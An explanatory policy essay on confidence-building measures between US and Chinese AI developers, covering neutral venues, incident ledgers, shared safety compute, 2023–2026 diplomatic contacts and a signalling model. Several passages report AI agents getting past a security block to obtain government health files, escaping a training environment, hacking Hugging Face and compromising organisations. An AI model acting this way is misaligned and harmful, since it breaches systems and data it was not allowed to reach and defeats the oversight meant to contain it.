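# Neutral Venues, Public Safety Reporting and Shared Safety Computing Between AI Developers in Rival Countries

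## Confidence-building measures and the contacts between rival AI powers so far

Most of the world's advanced AI models come from companies in the United States, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Neither government has much reliable information about how the other country's developers test their systems, what goes wrong in their laboratories, or how they respond. Three measures recur in proposals to close this gap: meetings in places neither side controls, accident records that the other side can read, and computing power reserved for safety research.

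Neutral venues, public safety reporting and shared safety computing are all diplomatic tools known as confidence-building measures. These are steps, usually voluntary, that let rivals see enough of each other's conduct to fear it less, without limiting what either may build. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites the UN's standard definition of them as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce tension and build mutual trust. Puscas adds that the right measures depend on the field, and that rivals have to design the procedures together for them to produce any trust.

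### Helsinki and Stockholm

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, agreed to tell each other in advance about large military exercises. They feared surprise attack. An army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an invasion, and a neighbour who cannot tell the difference may mobilise in response. Advance notice makes these movements somewhat less alarming. The same states went further in the Stockholm Document of 1986.

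| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that call for notice | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | a strip 250 km deep along the European frontier | everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | at the host's discretion | the host must invite them from 17,000 troops upwards |
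| Inspection | none | on request, without right of refusal, up to three a year on one state's territory |

The last row marks the addition of verification to confidence-building measures. Verification means checking by inspection, sensors or data that a party keeps a commitment, without relying on its word. The Stockholm rules let a state that had received no notice of an exercise send inspectors to check that none was under way, which the Helsinki rules did not allow.

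Neither the Helsinki nor the Stockholm document required any country to give up weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them. Verification can therefore accompany a promise of openness, as at Stockholm, or a promise to disarm, as in the 1987 treaty. A confidence-building measure can also exist without verification, as at Helsinki.

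Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability as a trap. An AI measure that requires openness but sets no limits gives them less to suspect. It still gives them some reason for suspicion, because notice and inspection reveal things that a weaker party may prefer to hide.

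Governments disagree about what such measures should lead to. Puscas reports that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding law, while Türkiye wanted the measures first, to prepare for binding law. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not substitute for confidence-building. Puscas also found that governments had hardly begun to discuss together what such measures for AI would consist of.

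Two Cold War agreements come up often in the AI debate. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet representatives signed an agreement in Geneva creating the Moscow–Washington hotline, a telegraph link that the two governments used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules of conduct for their navies in international waters and included provisions on notice of naval exercises. Both agreements were bilateral and narrow, and dealt with accidents and misreadings rather than the size of arsenals.

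### Levels of talks, and the three tools

Diplomats classify contacts between rivals by who takes part. Track 1 is official talks between governments, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. In Track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts and can float ideas without committing their governments. The US-China political party dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026 came close to this type. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that American party representatives, strategists and business people met Chinese departments, universities and research institutes there, and that Foreign Minister Wang Yi urged cooperation on AI when he met the American participants. In Track 2, scientists or former officials talk without serving officials and pass what they learn to people in power.

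A neutral venue, the first of the three tools, is a place or convening body that neither rival controls and both will attend. Switzerland served as one in 2024.

An incident ledger is a lasting record of AI incidents in a common format, open to the public or to its members. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its authorised scope. A typical entry would be a case from June 2026. Chinese state television reported in *中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was collecting Australian medical data when it ran into a security block, worked out a way past it into a government health data portal and obtained internal files. OpenAI apologised publicly in September. A ledger lets many readers compare cases years later, whereas an incident channel is a direct line for one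 government to send another an urgent warning of a serious AI incident.

Safety-only compute (a descriptive label, not an established term) is computing power that the parties agree to use only for testing AI systems and making them safer. For example, American and Chinese researchers might use a cluster of chips in a third country to test models for dangerous behaviour, but would not be allowed to train stronger models on it.

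### What the Cold War model leaves out

The governments that promised in 1975 to give notice of military exercises also commanded the troops. AI technology is held by private companies, so a government can pass on only what the companies tell it or what it can find out for itself. In a May 2026 interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on relations with China, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading American companies and said that everything they had done with the government had been voluntary. An American promise to warn Beijing of an accident in a private laboratory therefore depends on the company first warning Washington.

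AI also does not divide into civil and military kinds. Unlike an armoured division, which has no civilian use, a single AI model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in that bank's defences. Anthropic's model Mythos, which appeared in spring 2026, alarmed both governments for this reason. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, financial institutions and health systems. Military staff have also used ordinary chatbots in their work. CCTV News retold a September 2026 CNN report about an American naval patrol that had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report placed nuclear material on board. An officer checked again and found that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The overlap between civil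 and military uses complicates confidence-building measures, because a frank account of how a model failed may help a rival make its own models safer but may also show the rival how to attack.

Software can also be copied, so a developer that deletes a model in front of witnesses may still have a copy elsewhere, whereas a missile cut up in front of inspectors is gone. Developers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its files. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers until it performs nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. The office said in its memo that the copies lose the safeguards of the originals, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. The Helsinki and Stockholm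 thresholds were workable because troop formations are visible, and a model is a file with no close equivalent.

### Official contact between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

The governments have discussed AI at the highest level six times since 2023, counting the Geneva meeting of officials as a summit. Only two of those meetings, in Geneva and Lima, took place in a third country.

In November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco, and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing.

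The US-China dialogue on AI met for the first time in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, which suggests that Beijing treated AI as part of the wider relationship. Each side published its own account. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the meeting produced no joint statement or cooperation project. American participants later complained that the Chinese had turned the conversation to export controls.

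On the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the two leaders' first substantive commitment on AI. Press accounts often overstate its scope. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect a launch and the networks that carry orders. The official wording covers only the decision to use a weapon. The commitment also came with no procedure for checking compliance.

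The contacts then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue but found little interest. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' dealings on AI were mainly about chips and computing power for more than a year.

The mood changed after Mythos, and ahead of President Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials told reporters that they wanted a line of communication on AI but had not settled its form. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, and Bessent and Trump gave rather different impressions of it. Bessent expected a protocol on best practice that would keep powerful models from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard for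 competitors to agree on them.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared for the September 2026 Washington summit in trade talks held in the United States the weekend before. The talks also covered AI, according to the headline of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's official news agency, Xinhua, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

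The White House used different terms for the same agreement. Its fact sheet, summarised for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's bulletin uses only "AI". On 29 September Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the official American name for AI. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a specialist could easily misread a channel for "SI incidents" as covering nothing that exists today.

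Differences in vocabulary have been a problem for confidence-building before. When the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted its first measures on cyber conflict in 2013, its members recognised that they might misunderstand one another without agreed terms. One of the measures was to exchange lists of national terminology.

It is unclear how much of the September agreement was in place by late autumn. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, a New York institute, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood the channel to be running already. On 10 November Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish one, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A later Straits Times report, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described only an agreement in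 principle to explore a notification mechanism of unclear scope. Rudd was repeating what he had heard, and the safer reading is that the governments had agreed on a channel but had not shown that it worked.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to American AI chips through data centres abroad. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

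VOA, the American government's broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, said the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. It also raised the question of whether human involvement would mean approving a whole operation or each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Shenzhen understanding appears to reach much further than Lima, from nuclear weapons to all major military action, but it rests on a television interview by one side's finance minister, whereas the Lima commitment has an official text. It is weaker still by the standard of the Helsinki model, since it doesn't require either side to notify the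 other of anything.

**The November dialogue.** In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the new talks were meant to prevent misunderstanding between two systems. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be closer to a working confidence-building measure than anything in the earlier meetings. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and described the preparations as part of the two countries' trade consultations. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or produced any document.

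There is no agreed count of the rounds held so far. UDN called the September talks between Bessent and He the first AI dialogue. But on 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting. She referred the question to the responsible department and did not say that the mechanism had already met, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

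The next scheduled occasion for contact was the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Trump golf resort in Miami, Florida. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump had told Fox News that Xi would attend and the two would meet, with no mention of AI. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had described the United States as cutting back the summit's agenda, with the meeting of the two presidents as the likely main event. The presidents had a more pressing subject than AI, since their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

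## The case for neutral meetings and public reporting

The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resemble confidence-building proposals that researchers had been making since at least 2023. These researchers worry that a government that knows little about a rival's laboratories may mistake an accident there for an attack. They also worry that it will assume the rival is skipping safety work to gain speed, and let its own developers do the same. They think regular meetings and honest reporting would reduce both dangers without either side having to slow down first.

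### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which confidence-building measures might suit AI, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) proposed seven measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, companies that would have to carry out the measures, though they did not write on their employers' behalf.

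A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Red teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. In a table-top exercise, officials or experts talk through an imagined crisis.

| Measure | Uncertainty it was meant to reduce | Obstacle the authors saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | whether a person or a machine caused an escalation, and where the other side's red lines lie | the other side may not answer, as when China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary in the spy-balloon crisis of February 2023 |
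| Incident sharing | which weaknesses and unexpected behaviours other developers have found | no agreed definition of an incident, unclear incentives to report, trade secrets and user privacy |
| Transparency reports and system cards | what a model can do and how it failed in tests | outsiders struggle to check the contents, and a rival may overstate or understate |
| Content provenance and watermarks | whether a video, image or text is genuine | people can strip or forge watermarks, and states like operations that nobody can trace to them |
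| Joint red teaming | which dangerous abilities a model has | US arms-export rules limit what testers may share with foreigners |
| Table-top exercises | how the other side would handle an emergency | where trust is low, even a simulation is hard to organise |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | whether other developers' models refuse dangerous requests | the same export rules, and refusals cover only dangers that someone has already discovered |

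A disaster in 1988 illustrates the need for hotlines. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians after its crew, using the most advanced air-defence system of the day, mistook it for a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he kept quiet because he trusted the Vincennes's equipment more than his own judgment. A foreign government watching such an event has to guess whether it was an order, a human mistake or a malfunction. AI makes the guess harder, but a hotline at least lets the government ask what happened.

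Shoker and colleagues expected governments to resist revealing what their technology can do, and to resist limits on it even more unless rivals accepted the same limits. They therefore proposed sharing safety work while keeping performance research private. A model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, whereas its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure, and a company can publish its methods for producing the refusal without revealing the capability. They noted that companies were often willing to release safety tests for this reason. In practice, however, safety findings also reveal capabilities, which is why arms-export rules are among the obstacles to sharing them.

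The proceedings contain early versions of two of the three tools. For incident sharing, participants wanted a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, like the public databases that already collected press reports of AI failures. It would need funding and a reliable third party with enough staff to check the entries. For exercises and red teaming, the proceedings suggest the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva and NATO's cyber defence centre as hosts, though Beijing would be unlikely to regard the NATO centre as neutral.

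The list did not include safety-only compute. The closest suggestion was that states which accept monitoring could get access to shared testing infrastructure, and later to data and subsidies. Shoker and colleagues doubted that data would tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty. They also warned that diplomats often know too little about the technology to negotiate over it, and that weaker countries might expect openness to hurt them most.

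### What governments said they would accept

Governments considered similar ideas in a UN study by Puscas, published a year after the workshop proceedings. Delegates from every UN regional group met in late May 2024 and rated possible measures separately for political acceptability and likely impact. They used a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high), with 3 meaning moderate.

| Proposed measure | Acceptability | Impact |
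|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Track 2 exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice in testing, voluntarily | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| New international mechanism for exchanges on safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates liked unofficial meetings and voluntary publication, and were less keen on new institutions. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of neutral venues and public reporting, because scientists can meet and developers can publish without a new treaty body. But delegates rated national strategies the most acceptable measure, and these, as Puscas notes, require little of a government. They expected agreement on the riskiest uses to have the most impact, but it would require a firmer commitment and they rated it less acceptable.

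The scores come from one workshop, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. Some delegates scored the new international mechanism highly. Others may have scored it low because small delegations already struggle to staff the existing forums. If so, the low average reflects workload more than dislike of the idea. The survey also covered only governments, so it does not show whether a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would open its records.

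### The case as supporters put it in 2025 and 2026

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, set out a detailed Chinese version of the case three weeks before the Washington summit. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that a false warning or an unintended cyber operation by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that a government that distrusts the other side may have little time to find out whether it was one. She therefore wants the two governments to tell each other about major AI incidents, unexpected behaviour in advanced models and newly found vulnerabilities.

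As a first step, Xiao proposes that each government name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She prefers this small step to an ambitious design because neither government yet has good links to the companies and universities that hold most of the expertise. She also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare methods of testing and incident reporting.

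Xiao argues for meeting in third countries mainly because this would protect the people who attend. Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and those who do may worry that a frank technical conversation will make future travel harder or cause political or regulatory trouble for their employers. Meeting in a third country, or online, would let them compare methods and disagree at less risk. This argument is more practical than the usual one about symbolism. It also implies that a venue can fail even with both governments' official support if participants still fear what will happen when they get home.

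Xiao criticises the US government for wanting to discuss shared dangers while it expands sanctions and export controls. She also criticises the Chinese government for not publishing clear aims for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to shape the agenda. She considers the remaining obstacles more political than technical, since experts already discuss many of these subjects in unofficial talks.

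Her own centre has run one such series with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The confusion over "super intelligence" in September shows why such reports are useful. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, argues in the same volume that the two countries should begin with less sensitive subjects and come to see themselves as sharing a risk as well as competing. Xiao adds that, in her experience, experts on both sides have similar fears about where AI is heading. She is well placed to know, but she has a stake in the talks, and agreement among the experts who choose to attend them may not extend to their governments.

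American supporters tend to promise less. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), expected little from the September summit but thought it could prepare the ground for more serious coordination. He pointed to that summer's incidents. OpenAI models had broken out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, and Anthropic had found that its models had compromised three organisations. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also acted outside the limits of their tests. Developers in both countries therefore have failures to report, which makes an exchange easier to propose than if only one side had failures to disclose. Xiao adds that a Chinese open model from Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the Hugging Face attack.

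Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) gave much the same advice in the title of a piece written as the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that the two countries' policies already overlap considerably on labelling AI-made content, one of the measures from the 2023 workshop. Researchers also cooperate more than their governments do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of collaborators for American researchers and has stayed ahead since. But safety research is less international, and most of it comes from Americans working without foreign co-authors.

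Other supporters want these measures because they might lead to binding limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that rivals tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This would help each side judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophically dangerous, and lay the diplomatic groundwork for verification later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path that starts with a joint US-China declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

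By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends confidence-building for military AI because the time for arms control may not have come. Xiao's stated aim of keeping competition from turning into avoidable crises is more modest still. Supporters can thus agree on a first step while disagreeing about the final goal. This helps them form a coalition, but it also gives a suspicious government reason to fear that reporting accidents now will lead to limits later.

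### How suspicion leads to haste

The other half of the case, beyond accidents that look like attacks, is about speed. It draws on an older theory of how two parties who both want peace can frighten each other into a fight. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, gave the classic illustration in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An armed householder comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

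In AI, the argument starts with a developer that cannot see how a foreign competitor tests its models. The developer assumes that the competitor is cutting corners, because it would lose its lead if it wrongly assumed otherwise. If the competitor is going to release a poorly tested model anyway, extra months of testing seem to do little except put the developer behind, so it shortens its tests. The competitor can see the release date but not the test records, takes the quick release as proof of recklessness, and speeds up as well. Credible evidence that the competitor tests carefully would interrupt this sequence at the start, because it would undermine the developer's initial assumption.

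The theory concerns governments, but governments may judge each other by what companies do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also suggest that a government that fears an American lead might develop AI more recklessly to keep up. This conjecture is hard to test because a developer that drops a safety check out of fear of a rival is unlikely to disclose it.

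Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He treats trust as an estimate of how likely the other side is to prefer cooperating to taking advantage. Cooperation becomes worthwhile once this estimate passes a threshold. A state can raise its rival's estimate by taking steps that a trustworthy state would accept but an untrustworthy one would find too risky. Kydd interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces in the late 1980s as such steps.

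### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a developer must either race or restrain itself by finishing its safety tests, even if that takes months. Its payoff depends on what its rival does.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

Restraint is worth 4 to a developer if its rival also shows restraint and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 if both race. If *q* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *q* is greater than 2/3.

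Now suppose that rivals are either careful or reckless, that only careful ones restrain, and that the developer initially believes there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is careful. Restraint then has an expected value of 1.6 and racing 2.4, so the developer races. It would race even if the rival were in fact careful and wanted the same outcome.

Then the rival publishes a safety report. Suppose 80% of careful rivals and 60% of reckless ones would publish such a report. Careful rivals who publish make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of all cases, and reckless rivals who publish make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The developer should therefore put the chance that this rival is careful at 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.47. If only 10% of reckless rivals could publish the report, they would make up 0.06 of all cases, and the chance would be 0.32 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.84.

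| | Chance that the rival is careful | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| After a report that 60% of reckless rivals would send | 0.47 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| After a report that 10% of reckless rivals would send | 0.84 | 3.37 | 2.84 |

Careful rivals send both reports equally often, but only the second changes the developer's decision. With these payoffs and this starting estimate, a report changes the decision only if careful rivals are more than three times as likely to send it as reckless ones. If 80% of careful rivals send it, that means fewer than about 27% of reckless ones do. A report is therefore more useful when it is harder for a reckless rival to send.

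Weak reports from the same company probably would not be independent evidence, because a reckless company that has learned to write one reassuring report can write more in the same way. If they were independent, four of the easy kind would bring the estimate to about 0.68, just over the threshold.

A demanding reporting system can also harm careful rivals. If reckless rivals submit the hard report only 10% of the time, a missing report lowers the estimated probability that a rival is careful from 0.4 to about 0.13. Only 80% of careful rivals report, so one in five would be misjudged this way. This would happen in practice too, since Puscas found that states had left out or botched declarations on biology because they lacked trained staff or their agencies failed to coordinate. A shared format and help with filling it in would therefore protect honest parties as well as inform suspicious ones.

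The example also assumes that a careful rival always shows restraint, but a careful rival may race because it distrusts the developer. At an estimate of 0.84, the developer should show restraint only if careful rivals do so at least 79% of the time. Both sides therefore have to issue reports, and each needs some assurance that the other has read and believed them, which is a reason to hold meetings as well as keep records.

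### What makes a report hard to fake

Economists and political scientists call an act of this kind a costly signal. A reckless party would find it harder or more expensive to perform than a careful one would, so it helps an observer tell them apart. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who used it in 1973 to explain why people take degrees in subjects they will never use. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states that a signal separates two types of sender completely only if sending it brings a net gain to one type and a net loss to the other.

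High cost alone doesn't meet that condition. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, where a state bears a cost now whatever it does later, and tying hands, where it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest apply this distinction to how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, which is a different question from safety testing. They conclude that sunk costs work badly there. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it will bear the same cost and wait. A reckless AI company could likewise fund a large safety institute if that persuaded competitors to slow down.

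Tying hands is more promising because it penalizes deception. Schelling had made the underlying point that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." This gives supporters a reason to want public reports. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker and so prove little. If a company publishes a false account of its tests, however, its employees, customers and regulators can contradict it.

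Specific reports are better evidence of care than general statements. A developer that never ran a test can still write that it takes safety seriously, but it will struggle to produce dated records of the test, the failures it found and a description precise enough for outsiders to reproduce them. Readers may take an accident report as a sign of carelessness. It counts as evidence of care only if they understand that a reckless developer would often have missed the accident or hidden it. If readers punish every admission, developers will soon stop reporting accidents.

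The 2023 workshop's measures differ greatly by this standard. A system card is easy to imitate because outsiders struggle to check it, and Shoker and colleagues recommended backing such documents with joint red teaming. A reckless developer has much more to fear from taking part if a rival's experts can attack its model. A hotline reveals almost nothing about how careful its users generally are, though it may still prevent a war. Puscas passes on a useful question from a UN expert group on outer space, which asked who could confirm that a state had carried out each proposed measure.

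Neutral meetings are mostly talk, which proves little by itself, but they make reports harder to fake. Experts who meet regularly can ask how a test was run, request missing data and compare the answer with last year's. Patell and Guest make a related point about diplomacy in general, which provides a forum for negotiating and monitoring signals that are harder to fake. Regular contact also helps when a developer's leaders or their aims change, because a report shows only how the developer behaved under its present leadership.

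### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The worked example depends on a developer preferring to be careful alongside a careful rival (worth 4) over racing ahead of one (worth 3). If racing ahead of a careful rival is worth 5 instead, restraint still brings 4*q*, but racing now brings 2 + 3*q*, which is larger for every possible value of *q*. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it, reassurance does not change the developer's choice.

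Models of AI races often make a similar assumption. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The unsafe choice gives the better immediate payoff whatever the other company does. At the end, a company may lose all its winnings, and this risk depends on how often it chose unsafe development itself. Each company therefore has a reason to be careful, but that reason is its own risk of disaster, which a rival's reports do not change.

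*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that models of AI races should include signals, partly because they can make repeated prisoner's dilemmas easier to resolve. A developer that expects to face the same rival many times can reward restraint and punish racing, if it can tell which one the rival chose. This works less well if the developers expect a single round to decide the outcome.

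The people in charge disagree, and their beliefs largely determine which set of payoffs is closer to the truth. Welch quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that racing ahead of a careful rival is the best result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a slower pace so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have agreed with him. Their position fits the first table better, if they mean it and Chinese developers agree.

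The payoffs may also shift as the technology improves. Patell and Guest warn that today's penalties may do little to make a side keep its promise once it expects to gain overwhelming power by breaking it. If they are right, reports and meetings have their best chance of reducing haste while neither side believes it is close to such power. The value of a warning that an accident was not an attack depends much less on these payoffs, because even a government determined to win the race would rather not start a war over a malfunction.

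## The case for working in parallel without agreements

Reports and meetings reduce haste only if each side believes what it hears and acts on it. A second group of analysts, mostly American, thinks the two governments can do useful work without believing each other. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects the most important decisions to come from within each country. Each government would make its own models safer because it considers this essential to its security, whatever the other does, and any binding agreements would be an added benefit.

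Contact between the two sides would still improve each side's methods, for example by letting experts compare how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its human operator. It would also show each side what the other is doing, which could reduce the suspicion that leads to haste. Each side could learn from the other. Chinese regulators have several years' experience registering and testing models, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

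Events since July fit Sheehan's low expectations for binding rules. At the APEC summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described that month is close to what Sheehan proposed.

### Intentions and understanding

Sheehan thinks trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants the talks to make each side confident that the other understands the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, rather than confident in the other's intentions.

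Suppose Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously and are testing for it. The Americans can't take their word for it, but they can ask what tasks the test contains, how the testers chose a passing score and what they changed after a model failed. Sheehan thinks such a conversation often shows whether the other side has put real thought and effort into the problem. He admits that this doesn't guarantee action, and would also analyze the other side's interests to predict what it might do.

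Experts who can't explain a test are probably not running a good one. A good explanation is weaker evidence that developers run the test, because their government may let them skip it. Under the signalling model, a careful rival and a reckless one with equally good scientists would give equally good answers. Even poor answers can mislead if they come from the wrong people, such as diplomats, who may struggle with technical questions that their country's laboratories could answer.

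### When a rival should have a safety technique

Better safety methods may also make a rival's models more useful. Sheehan suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a direct technical exchange seems too risky, he would shift the discussion to general approaches to testing.

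The figures illustrate a ratio, and officials could not calculate them for a real technique. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that tests for extreme risks are still new and largely unstandardised. Knight and Singer (2026) suggest a more practical dividing line in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. The two countries would discuss how to organise red teams and run safety tests, but withhold their specific tactics for making models misbehave.

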